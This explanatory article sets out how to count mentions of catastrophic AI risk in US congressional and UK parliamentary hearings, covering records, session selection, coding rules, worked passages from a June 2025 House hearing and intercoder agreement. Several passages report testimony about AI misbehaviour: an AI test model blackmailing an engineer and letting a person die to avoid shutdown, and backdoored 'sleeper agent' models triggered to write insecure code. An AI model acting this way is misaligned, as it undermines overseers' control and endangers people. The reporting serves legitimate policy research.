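# How Often Catastrophic Risk Comes Up in US Congressional and UK Parliamentary AI Hearings

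## What are AI hearings, and what record do they leave?

An AI hearing is a formal session at which a committee of legislators takes testimony about artificial intelligence (AI) from invited witnesses and questions them. Since 2023, committees of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have questioned hundreds of witnesses about AI, including company executives, academics and government officials. Some witnesses and legislators have spoken of AI as a possible cause of mass death or human extinction. Others have focused on employment, discrimination, competition with China or economic growth.

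Any count of how often catastrophic risk comes up depends on which sessions a researcher includes and which record of them they read. Congress and Parliament run their committees differently, and every archive of their proceedings has gaps, so two careful researchers can reach different figures for the same period.

### Hearings in Congress

The House and the Senate divide their work among committees, each covering a field such as commerce or the judiciary. A member of the majority party chairs each committee, and the leading member from the other party is its "ranking member." Hearings are the main formal way committees collect information early in policymaking, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

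The committee chair controls the subject of a hearing. Senate staff typically write a memorandum on the need for a hearing, its scope and its possible witnesses, then seek the chair's approval. According to a staff checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), they also notify the committee's members at least a week ahead and arrange for an official reporter to transcribe the proceedings. House chairs must announce the date, place and subject a week in advance, unless the committee waives the requirement or the chair and ranking member agree there is good reason to hold the hearing sooner. The choice of subject strongly affects a count of topics, because a hearing on AI and the electricity supply will include little talk of biological weapons, whatever its witnesses think about them.

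Witnesses need an invitation to testify. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them beforehand. Committees generally seek a range of views but may choose to hear only one side, according to a companion guide on witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. Rules in both chambers entitle the minority party to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, except in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Members rarely invoke these rules formally. In the House, the entitlement is mostly a fallback, because the majority usually invites the minority's preferred witnesses after some negotiation, as Christopher Davis explained in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). Even when the minority forces an extra day, the chair sets the date, and the committee need not allow testimony that strays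 from the announced subject.

Witnesses submit written testimony before they speak, at least one day ahead in the Senate. House committees must, as far as practicable, require written statements in advance and limit witnesses to "brief summaries" of them at the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The spoken testimony is therefore shorter than the written version, and a witness who writes two pages about loss of control may not mention it when speaking. House witnesses from outside government must also attach a curriculum vitae and disclose related federal grants and foreign payments, which makes it easier to sort witnesses by background later.

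Members then question the witnesses. Under the House's five-minute rule, each member may question each witness for five minutes, and the chair usually alternates between the parties in order of seniority. Some committees allow further rounds, or let a few members or staff question for up to an hour. The questioning is usually a series of short exchanges on different topics, so anyone who wants to pursue one risk at length has little chance to do so. Members can send witnesses written questions afterwards, and the answers become part of the printed record.

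### Inquiries in Parliament

British select committees, in both the House of Commons and the House of Lords, organize their work around inquiries. An inquiry investigates one topic through written and oral evidence and usually ends in a report, according to UK Parliament's *Inquiry* page. Oral evidence is the British term for what witnesses tell a committee in session. UK Parliament's general guide, *Select Committees*, uses "hearing" mainly for sessions with candidates for public appointments, so a search for "AI hearings" on British websites will miss most of the relevant material.

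In the Commons, a departmental committee of up to 11 members chooses a line of inquiry and invites written evidence by a deadline. The committee publishes submissions on its web page, and a good one can lead to an invitation to give oral evidence, according to Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *Select committees currently accepting written evidence* (2025). A sizeable inquiry then holds several oral sessions over weeks or months. Members may confer privately before a session. The UK Parliament timetable for a June 2026 session on parliamentary questions, for instance, set aside 15 minutes for this before the public part. The committee then publishes a report, and the government undertakes to reply within two months where possible. Lords committees work in much the same way but do not shadow government departments. The Lords also appoints special inquiry committees that finish within a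 year.

A single public session of oral evidence is a fairer unit of comparison than a whole British inquiry. An inquiry with six oral sessions resembles six American hearings, so it offers more chances for someone to mention extinction than one hearing does. Comparing the share of British inquiries that mention extinction with the share of American hearings that do would therefore inflate the British figure.

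Written material is harder to compare because the main written statements in Congress come from people the committee chose, while those in Parliament come from anyone who answered a call for evidence, and an organized campaign can multiply them. A large number of British submissions about extinction would show that many people wanted the committee to consider it, but not that the committee had raised it. The British process also regularly produces a committee report and a government reply, where readers can check whether a topic from the sessions appears in the conclusions.

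### What a count looks for

Researchers count topics using content analysis, which means sorting passages of text into categories by fixed rules, then comparing the number in each. They first write a coding scheme, which lists the categories with rules and examples, and then divide each transcript into units. A common unit is the speaker turn, an uninterrupted stretch of speech by one person.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or irreversible harm to society, and it has four categories. Extinction is the death of all human beings. Loss of control covers AI systems that act against human intentions and that people cannot stop or correct. Biological weapons count when AI makes it easier to design, produce or release a disease that could kill very large numbers of people. Cyber catastrophe means AI-assisted attacks on computer systems that do damage on a comparable scale,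 for example by shutting down power or water across a country. It does not include ordinary online fraud and data theft.

Four other subjects compete with these for a committee's time. "Jobs" covers unemployment, wages and training. "Bias" covers unfair treatment of groups of people by AI systems, for instance in hiring, lending or policing. "China" covers rivalry with the country and threats from it. "Innovation" covers investment, research, adoption and the wish to keep regulation light.

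A plain word search cannot replace this sorting. At a Senate hearing on September 10, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz told a subcommittee that "the race is existential to the future of the American economy." He was talking about competition with China, but a search for "existential" would wrongly count the remark as a mention of extinction risk. A word search would also miss a speaker who used none of the expected words to describe machines that nobody can switch off. *Parlex*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a search tool for civil servants that looks for passages with a similar meaning as well as for matching words. DSIT officials gave the passages that word searches miss as one reason for building it.

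The September 2025 hearing also shows why a single turn may need several labels. Senator Ted Budd, who chaired it, opened with a speech of about two printed pages. He hoped for careers "enhanced by AI, but not replaced by it," warned of Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and asked how Congress could remove obstacles for innovators. If the coding scheme allows only one category per turn, two of those three subjects are not counted.

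### Which record to read

No single record serves for everything. The main ones differ as follows.

| Record | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Official US print | Speech, prepared statements, letters, answers to written questions | Hearings from recent months; closed sessions |
| Press or commercial transcript | Speech, often within a day or two | Written testimony and later answers; many hearings of little news interest |
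| UK oral evidence transcript | Questions and answers from a public session | Private discussion; written evidence, which has its own pages |
| Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament | Debates and statements by members | Select committee evidence |
| Witness database | Names, employers, dates; sometimes speech divided by speaker | Hearings that its makers have not processed |

Official prints are the fullest American source, but they are slow to appear. The hearing that Budd chaired had one witness, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The typesetting stamp on its print, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), dates the file to February 9, 2026, five months after Kratsios testified. A researcher who counted from official prints in January 2026 would have missed the hearing, and a chart built this way will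 tend to show a fall in AI hearings over its last few months even if committees are holding more of them.

Using press transcripts for recent hearings and official prints for older ones would distort the count, because the prints include material that nobody spoke in the room. In the September 2025 print, the appendix begins on page 35 and the last item in the table of contents starts on page 52, so around a third of the volume is unspoken. The appendix contains letters and statements from industry groups, along with Kratsios's answers to written questions from five senators. If only the older hearings include such appendices, the amount of text per hearing will drop over time for reasons unrelated to what legislators care about. A trend over time should rest on spoken words alone, or on prepared statements alone, with the same parts taken from every hearing.

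Official prints contain mistakes as well. This one lists Senator Tammy Baldwin as a senator from Minnesota, although its member roster correctly places her in Wisconsin. The error doesn't affect a count of topics but would distort a tally by state. Several House committees also have rules on how witnesses may correct their transcripts, so the printed wording can differ from the video.

Databases make searching quicker, but they add another layer between the researcher and the hearing. POPVOX, an organization that publishes information about Congress, runs a Senate Witness Explorer whose entries come from the tables of contents of published hearings. Its entry for this hearing, *AI've Got a Plan*, correctly lists Kratsios as the only witness, but gives September 10, 2025 as both the hearing date and the date of issue, so the entry doesn't show the five-month delay. Because the database draws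 on published records, it has no entry for a hearing whose record hasn't been published yet.

The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* offers transcripts divided by speaker, so researchers can separate senators from witnesses. Its directory lists 3,564 people across all subjects but does not state which committees or years it covers, so a user cannot tell whether a missing hearing never took place or was left out of the database. That makes it a poor source for calculating percentages, though it is good for finding passages.

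Hansard, the UK Parliament's official and searchable record, covers debates. Transcripts of select committee evidence are on the committees' own pages, so counting mentions of AI in Hansard alone, a common mistake, leaves them out. Parlex has the same limit. According to DSIT, Parlex's Hansard data goes back to 2020, and its sources are Hansard, information about members and written parliamentary questions, but no committee evidence. A Parlex search can show how often members raised extinction in debate since 2023, but almost nothing about what witnesses told committees.

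### Which sessions to include

The easiest way to compile a list of AI hearings is to look for AI in their titles. An online tracker called *Hearings* does roughly this. It includes congressional committee meetings with AI in the title or the committee's name, and its makers warn that coverage is partial.

One version of the list from spring 2026 had 40 entries, from March 2025 to May 2026. Seven of them seem to qualify only because of the committee's name. The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee on courts, intellectual property, artificial intelligence and the internet, so the list includes its sessions on the stone slab industry and on "court packing," or adding judges to a court for political advantage. Four more entries are business meetings, where members debate and vote on bills but hear no witnesses, including one with a daylight saving time bill first on its agenda.

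Entries like these lower any percentage calculated from the list. Suppose that 10 of the other 29 sessions contained a passage about catastrophe. The true share would be 34 percent, but a researcher who divided by all 40 entries would get 25 percent.

Omissions are probably the more serious problem, because they fall unevenly across subjects. A House subcommittee on infrastructure protection scheduled a hearing for April 29, 2026, on the security of data centers, telecommunications networks and space systems, where someone could naturally raise the risk of an AI-assisted attack on essential services. The hearing's title does not mention AI, and the tracker omits it, listing only a session on AI and the electricity grid for that day. Hearings on pandemics or chemical and biological defense can be missed in the same way. A filter on titles will tend to find general discussions of AI but miss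 those that treat it as one danger within another field, which is often how biological and cyber risks come up.

A better starting point is the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), the official summary of each day's business. Its committee section carries the note "Committees not listed did not meet," so a researcher can tell whether a committee sat on a given day. The researcher can then search the transcripts of all the listed meetings for AI and set a minimum, such as a certain number of speaker turns on the subject, for a session to qualify. This takes far more work than a title search. It also shows that closed hearings took place, but the public cannot read what anyone said in them. House committees may vote to close a hearing when testimony would endanger national security, and some of the frankest discussion of AI-enabled weapons may well take place there.

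Some other events resemble hearings. Committees sometimes hold roundtables, which the Congressional Research Service treats as a separate format for gathering information. A House subcommittee held one on AI in April 2026, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Min. Senators have also met experts behind closed doors, as in the Senate's AI forums of 2023, and any senator can book a room and invite speakers.

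Senator Bernie Sanders convened a panel on AI on April 29, 2026, and two summaries wrongly attributed it to the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) committee. Such mistakes can easily enter the data. Both summaries appeared on Citizen Portal, a website that publishes machine-written summaries of government meetings. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026) describes committee members pressing witnesses on existential risk and mentions remarks by "the chair." Citizen Portal's *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026) correctly describes Sanders convening a panel but still files the event under the HELP committee.

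The event was a discussion, not a committee hearing. Sanders brought together four scientists for about 75 minutes in a livestream from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). They were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, by video link from Beijing, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) also calls it a discussion. The Congressional Record's schedule of committee meetings for that day, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), does not list the HELP committee. Sanders could not have called a committee hearing alone, because a Senate hearing needs the chair's approval and the Senate HELP Committee names Bill Cassidy as its chair. Sanders is the ranking member, which probably explains the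 wrong label.

The two summaries carry a warning that AI wrote them and makes mistakes. Their smaller mistakes include names. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose estimate of the danger the panel discussed, appears as "Jeffrey Hinton," and Zeng appears as "Doctor Zhang." Human writers can also mislabel an event. Common Dreams announced a "bipartisan hearing" for September 2026 that The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* described as a private briefing.

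Counting the Sanders panel as a hearing would distort some measures more than others. In a hypothetical set of 30 genuine hearings, 12 mention catastrophe, in a total of 60 passages. Adding the panel, with 50 such passages of its own, would raise the share of sessions that mention catastrophe only from 40 to 42 percent, but would nearly double the number of passages, from 60 to 110. The added passages would all come from one legislator and four speakers who agreed that Hinton's estimate, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, was not overstated. Sanders complained at the event that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, so a researcher who recorded the panel as a Senate hearing would be treating it as evidence against his complaint.

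Leaving such events out entirely also has a drawback, because members of Congress do learn about AI at briefings and panels, and a senator who cannot persuade the chair to schedule a hearing on extinction may have no other platform. It makes sense to limit the main count to formal, public committee sessions with witnesses and a transcript, and to count roundtables and single-member panels separately. Closed forums can be listed by date and participants, since without a transcript there are no passages to count.

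## When does a passage count as concern about catastrophe?

In many passages of hearing transcripts, it is hard to tell whether the speaker is expressing concern about catastrophe. Legislators often mention a danger before asking about something else, repeat one raised by a witness, or mix it with the fear of falling behind China. A coding scheme needs written rules for such passages so that two people reading the same transcript get similar counts.

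A June 25, 2025 hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party is a good test of such rules. The committee questioned three witnesses for 100 minutes: Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a policy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present, 14 of whom spoke. The announced subject was rivalry with China, but speakers also raised rogue AI, incurable viruses and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

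### A small coding scheme

Four fields are enough for a usable scheme.

| Field | Options | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type | Extinction; loss of control; biological weapons; cyber catastrophe; jobs; bias; China; innovation; other or unspecified danger | Assign every type that applies. For a catastrophe code, the speaker must name or describe the harm |
| Speaker's role | Member (chair, ranking member or other); witness (company, government, university, policy group) | Check the name against the witness list |
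| Stance | Asserts, reports, asks, dismisses | Record two if the speaker clearly takes both |
| Raised first by | Member or witness | Record who first spoke of that risk type in the session |

The requirement to name a harm follows *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which coded 18 reports by AI committees in US states and counted a risk only where a report stated one explicitly. For example, "there is a risk that individual data is leaked" counted, but "Data privacy is important" did not. It also allowed several codes per passage, since many risks overlap.

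For part of their analysis, Migineishvili and colleagues also scored depth: 0 if a topic was absent, 1 if a report mentioned it in passing, and 2 if the report gave it a section of its own or developed it with a definition, several examples or recommendations. Because the reports ran from 5 to 100 pages, a short report could also score 2 if the topic was clearly a key consideration. Researchers could add the same score to a scheme for hearings, with a similar allowance for members, since one minute on loss of control takes up a fifth of a member's five minutes.

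Transcript errors can lead to wrong entries in the role field. In the June transcript, Representative Dusty Johnson asks Beall about data centers abroad, and the answer that follows is also labeled as Johnson's. Beall almost certainly gave that answer, so software that sorts speech by speaker label would attribute a witness's words to a member.

The stance field separates concern from mention. A witness who says that Nobel laureates fear losing control of AI is reporting a view and may not share it. A question can be neutral, although members often word theirs to express an opinion. Without this field, a speaker who ridicules talk of extinction would be counted as concerned about it.

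The last field helps show whether legislators bring up catastrophe themselves or only respond to witnesses. In June 2025 a member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, spoke of AI escaping human control before any witness had spoken. Beall was the first to mention engineered viruses and the destruction of power grids. But speaking order is weak evidence of where an idea came from. Witnesses file written testimony beforehand, and Krishnamoorthi told Clark that one of his own questions drew on something Clark had said at a previous meeting.

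### Rules for the hard cases

When a speaker calls something "existential," the coder should ask what would cease to exist. If the answer is an industry, the economy or America's lead over China, the passage gets no catastrophe code. Ted Cruz's remark about an "existential" race therefore gets none. If the answer is humanity, the code is extinction. If the speaker applies the word to AI without specifying the outcome, the word alone should not count as extinction, though other words in the passage may justify a different code.

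A mention of superintelligence does not by itself make a passage count as concern about catastrophe. At the June hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres described a race with China for superintelligence and compared it to the race for the atomic bomb. He said the winner would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. This counts as a passage about China because Torres treated superintelligence as a prize, not as a technology people might lose control of, as Beall feared.

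A speaker can also change a warning when repeating it. Beall said that a crisis could follow if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence. Johnson retold this as a crisis that would come "if we lose this race," and took the lesson to be that America had to win. Beall's warning belongs under loss of control and Johnson's under China.

A passage about cyber risk counts only if the speaker describes harm on a national scale. Krishnamoorthi's complaint that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, stores its users' information in China is therefore classed as concern about China and privacy. Clark's description of "sleeper agents" is a closer case. These are AI systems that behave normally until a trigger word makes them do something else, such as write insecure code. Someone could use one to prepare a devastating attack, but Clark described no such damage, so the passage doesn't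 count. This threshold is a matter of judgment, and a careful researcher would repeat the count with a lower one to see how much changes.

A passage that mentions "national security" without naming a harm does not count as concern about catastrophe, because the phrase is too broad. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) uses it more than fifteen times. Some of those passages concern biological weapons. In one, Anthropic asked a DeepSeek model 24 expert-level questions about turning biology into weapons, and the model refused to answer only four. Other passages concern "national security workflows" and how agencies could buy AI more quickly. A coder who accepted the phrase by itself would count advice on government purchasing as concern about catastrophe.

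The rule will also miss some real concern. In *Questions for the Record*, written replies to members that September, Clark (2025) urged Congress to expand the government's capacity to test AI for "national security relevant capabilities." A reader of the June testimony would know that Anthropic's own tests under that heading included designing genetic sequences for pandemic pathogens. Coders therefore need a limit on how far they may look for context. A sensible limit is the speaker's own statement or exchange. Coders could then use a harm named a minute earlier to interpret a vague phrase, but not a document from another month.

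A risk that a speaker raises only to dismiss counts as a mention but not as concern. The coder should judge the passage by its conclusion, since speakers often concede a point before arguing the other way. Clark wrote that DeepSeek's models did not create "materially new national security risks," but added in the same sentence that they often complied with harmful requests about biological weapons, and then asked Congress to act. The stance is therefore "asserts," even though the first part of the sentence looks like a dismissal on its own. In the question Clark was answering, Representative Haley Stevens wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, though by Clark's figures two Claude models had refused about half. A coder records what people said, so the overstatement does not affect the code.

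### Eight passages from one hearing

The table applies the scheme to eight passages in the order they appeared in the hearing. The passages illustrate different problems, so their proportions don't represent the hearing as a whole.

| Passage | Risk type | Stance | Raised first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar (chair): a new Cold War over AI | China | Asserts | Member |
| Krishnamoorthi (ranking member): film clip of a rogue AI army | Loss of control; China | Asserts | Member |
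| Krishnamoorthi: bunkers and the AGI Safety Act | Loss of control | Reports, asserts | Member |
| Beall (witness): two races | Loss of control; biological weapons; cyber catastrophe; China; innovation | Reports, asserts | Witness for biological and cyber risks; member for the rest |
| Mahnken (witness): too much worry about safety | China; innovation; unspecified danger | Dismisses the danger | Member |
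| Hinson (member): theft of American AI | China | Asserts | Member |
| Nunn (member): readiness for a cyberattack | China; cyber catastrophe doubtful | Asks | Witness for cyber risks |
| Tokuda (member): states losing control of AI | Loss of control; China | Reports, asks | Member |

The passages from John Moolenaar and Ashley Hinson are only about beating China. Moolenaar called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and said the choice was between freedom and "digital tyranny." Hinson accused Chinese laboratories of copying American inventions and said the consequences for national and economic security would be severe if they caught up. Most coders would read both passages this way. Someone could object that worldwide digital tyranny, which some people do fear, would be an irreversible harm to society. But it falls outside the four categories of catastrophe used for the count, so the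 objection is to the definition.

Krishnamoorthi's film clip is harder to code. After playing what he said was a scene from *The Matrix*, he described the last of humankind fighting an AI army that had "broken loose from human control." He said the army was a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. The passage can safely be coded as loss of control, but coding it as extinction is doubtful because he was recounting the plot of a film in which some people were still alive.

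In the next sentence, Krishnamoorthi said that China was doing all it could to take the lead in AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us." "Which" could refer to either China or AGI, so the "nightmare scenario" he then mentioned could be a machine revolt or Chinese supremacy. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted the lines about China and the nightmare but left out the film, so a coder working from that article would record only China. The transcript notes only that a video was shown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that the clip did not even come from *The Matrix*. The clip's source does not affect the code, which depends on what Krishnamoorthi said about the clip.

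He then turned to a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. He argued that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe," and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act to require that AGI be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He named no harm in these lines, so a coder who saw them alone could reasonably reject them under the rule on explicit harm. But the rogue army had come up less than a minute earlier, and in that context the lines are fairly clearly about loss of control.

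Beall's opening statement needs the most codes. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial dominance, a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. The other was toward superintelligence, and he called it "humanity against time." He reported warnings from Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners that people might lose control of very advanced systems. He then warned, in his own voice, that such systems "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" could destroy electric grids, create "incurable super viruses" and empty every bank account in the world.

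Coders could disagree about whether these last examples also belong under loss of control. "Wrong hands" suggests deliberate misuse, while "without guardrails" could cover accidents. Beall also called for deregulation, faster military adoption of AI, and a classified program to measure the risk of losing control, so the innovation code applies to him too.

Mahnken came closest to a dismissal. He said at one point that people needed to acknowledge the bad things that could happen, but also to move forward. When Johnson later asked whether putting too much weight on safety could slow the country down, Mahnken replied, "Absolutely." His greater worry was that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots worrying about all the things that could happen." He never said what those things were. A coder might treat this later remark as a dismissal of loss of control, because Krishnamoorthi and Beall had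 both raised that risk, but "unspecified danger" is the safer label. The choice affects the count of mentions but not the count of concern.

Representative Zach Nunn asked whether the country was ready for "an AI-accelerated cyberattack, a zero-day attack, or a larger threat." A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Nunn gave no target or scale, but he had just been talking about Chinese battle-planning software and an invasion of Taiwan, and a wartime attack could well be enormous. Mahnken's reply doesn't clarify whether Nunn meant a catastrophe, because it was about the danger that Chinese leaders would trust AI too much and stumble into a war. The passage belongs on a list of borderline cases, outside the main count.

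The clearest passage from a member is Jill Tokuda's. She said Beall's testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats," then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. The passage clearly counts as concern about loss of control. Whether it counts as concern about extinction is arguable, because she did not say what the existential threat would do. The China code is also arguable, since China appears mainly as a place where an accident could happen. Her stance is mixed, because she attributed the warning to Beall but framed her question in a way that suggests she accepted it.

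Only Tokuda used the word "existential" in the session, so a search for that word would have missed Krishnamoorthi and Beall. She ran out of time and asked for written answers, but the replies that Clark submitted in September address questions from two other members, Seth Moulton and Stevens, and none from her. A study that counted only answered questions could therefore miss her question. Including written questions would add what Stevens asked about biological weapons, although the transcript does not list Stevens among the members present.

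Later events should not affect any of these codes. In June 2025, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked how America could harness AI that conducts its own research and solves problems in ways "that we can't control," while keeping China from doing the same. Thirteen months later he co-sponsored a bill on shutting down AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). His words in 2025 are enough to justify codes for both loss of control and China. A coder who relied on the bill would treat members with later legislation more generously than the rest.

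### How two observers read the session

*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, reported that lawmakers had shown an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago." It described the hearing as mostly about beating China, but with "a substantive focus on safety concerns, too." It cited seven members as evidence: Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Johnson, Moran, Moulton, Neal Dunn and Ro Khanna.

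The coding scheme gives a shorter list. Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran clearly spoke of losing control of AI. Dunn is a borderline case. He asked about an Anthropic experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and said he was disturbed that his computer "could turn on me." The experiment did involve AI acting against human intentions, but it was a test, and the harm Dunn imagined was to his own bank account. The count is therefore three of the 14 members who spoke (21 percent), or five (36 percent) if Dunn and Nunn, the other borderline case, are included.

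The other three legislators on the newsletter's list described no harm in the four categories. Johnson said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many colleagues, but he then asked about data centers. Khanna asked whether outside testing of high-risk systems should be mandatory. Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit military AI, and was mainly worried about autonomous weapons. Transformer's seven is a fair count of legislators who took powerful AI seriously, but that category is broader than concern about catastrophe.

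Mowshowitz was gloomier. He thought most of the talk was rhetoric that took for granted that the contest between democracy and authoritarianism was what mattered, though he also found "some excellent questions" and praised Beall's account of the two races. He quoted the commentator Peter Wildeford, who had called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history." They can both be right, since a session can be mostly about China and still contain more about AGI than any earlier one. Testing Wildeford's comparison would require coding the earlier hearings by the same rules.

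A content analysis would miss some of what Mowshowitz objected to, because coders can record only what a witness says. He thought Clark had said many helpful things but "constantly pulled back from the brink" and withheld information that the members needed. Mowshowitz was working from the video, which probably explains why Khanna appears as "Connor" and Hinson once as "Hissen." Anyone using such commentary to find passages should check the names against the transcript.

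### What the percentage is a percentage of

Coders who agree about every passage can still report very different results, because the share depends on the unit they count. Suppose a hearing has 200 speaker turns and four witnesses, and only one witness mentions catastrophe, in eight turns. The share is then 4% of turns or 25% of witnesses.

| Unit | Mentioning catastrophe | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker turns | 8 of 200 | 4% |
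| Witnesses | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Members | None | 0% |
| Hearings | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Each figure is correct, so an advocate arguing that Congress was hearing about the danger could say that catastrophe came up in 100 percent of hearings, while an opponent could say that no legislator mentioned it. The share of hearings is especially easy to misread because a single sentence makes a session count. That share will also tend to rise if hearings get longer or have more witnesses, even if each speaker is no more likely to bring the subject up.

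Counting turns is also a problem because many are purely procedural, such as a chair calling on the next member. If 80 of the 200 turns in the invented example were procedural, excluding them would raise the share from 4 to 6.7 percent. Turns also vary widely in length. Beall's opening statement in June 2025 runs to more than 100 numbered lines of the transcript, while Clark used one word, "Correct," to confirm that an AI in an experiment had let a person die to save itself. Each counts as one turn, but Clark's can't be understood without the question before it.

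The count also depends on how a program or a person divides a speech into turns. The transcript repeats Krishnamoorthi's name after every poster and video in his opening statement, so a program that starts a new turn at each name would find seven turns, two of them about catastrophe (the rogue army and the AGI Safety Act). A person who treated the speech as one turn would count one out of one. Smaller units avoid some of this problem. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) coded statements of one to six lines, but with this method the researcher has to decide where each statement begins and ends.

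Coding whole hearings by their main subject is quicker and produces yet another answer. In *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), the House Select Committee on China presented the June session as an inquiry into how America could outpace authoritarian regimes. Coded by main subject, the session is a China hearing and is excluded from a count of hearings about catastrophe, but it counts in full if any mention of catastrophe is enough.

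For most purposes, it makes sense to report turns, speakers and hearings side by side, with members and witnesses separate. Of these, the share of turns best shows how much attention a subject got, and the share of members shows how widely legislators discussed it.

### How far two coders agree

Researchers usually test a coding scheme by having two people apply it independently to the same transcript. In another invented example, two coders read 200 turns and mark each one "yes" or "no" for concern about catastrophe.

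| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 182 | 186 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The two raters agree on 190 of the 200 turns, or 95 percent. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all of the agreement is on turns that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Two people who marked turns at random, and rarely chose "yes," would also agree most of the time.

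Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It starts from the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each coder says "yes." The first coder does so for 7 percent of turns and the second for 6 percent. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.07 × 0.06, or 0.42 percent, of turns. Both would say "no" to 0.93 × 0.94, or 87.42 percent. Chance agreement is therefore about 87.8 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

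kappa = (0.950 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.59 is much less impressive than 95 percent. The two figures differ so much because the category is rare. When almost every turn is a "no," chance agreement is already close to 100 percent, so each disagreement lowers kappa a lot. If the coders still disagreed about ten turns but agreed on "yes" for 95 and "no" for another 95, raw agreement would again be 95 percent, but chance agreement would drop to about 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.90.

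High raw agreement can mean little. If the second coder had marked every turn "no" without reading the transcript, the two coders would still have agreed on 186 turns, or 93 percent, but kappa would have been zero.

Kappa is also unstable with so few positive cases. If the second coder changed two of the disputed turns from "no" to "yes," so that both coders said "yes" to ten, kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.69. A researcher who tests the scheme on a single hearing could get a good or bad score largely by luck. Testing it on several hearings, including some known to contain a lot of talk about catastrophe, gives a more stable score.

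Similar totals can also hide disagreement. The first coder marked 7 percent of turns as mentioning catastrophe and the second marked 6 percent, but they agreed on only eight of the 18 turns that at least one of them marked. The share is 4 percent if both coders must say "yes" and 9 percent if either is enough. A change from 5 to 7 percent between two years would fall inside that range and could come entirely from differences in how the coders judged the turns.

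Readers of some studies cannot make this check. In the work on state committees, one author applied the finished codebook to all 18 reports and presented the results to the others for agreement. Such discussion can catch mistakes, but it does not show how often two people coding separately would have disagreed. Researchers who count hearings should publish all four numbers from their agreement table, along with the disputed passages, so that readers who would have coded Nunn's question or Krishnamoorthi's film clip differently can work out how that would change the total.

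## Who is called to testify about AI?

A committee that invites three AI safety researchers will probably hear more about loss of control than one that invites three bankers, even if the members of both are equally worried. Mentions of catastrophic risk could therefore rise or fall just because committees invite different people. There are good figures on witnesses to Congress, but they are grouped by employer, which does not show who is most likely to raise the subject.

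### How many witnesses, and from which sectors

The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then jumped to 131 in 2023, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's web summary reports that the number dropped in 2024 and rose to 102 in 2025. The summary's headline, that the number has grown twentyfold since 2017, is correct but omits that the 2025 number was 22 percent below the 2023 peak.

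To find the hearings, Stanford HAI searched titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "automation," then checked by hand that AI was the central focus. The search produced 425 witness appearances at 107 hearings, about four per hearing, with repeat witnesses counted each time they testified. Like a search of titles alone, this method probably misses some witnesses on biological and cyber risks. The appendix gives January 30, 2025 as the end of the data, which must be a mistake, because Congress could not have heard 102 witnesses on AI by then, and January 2026 is more likely.

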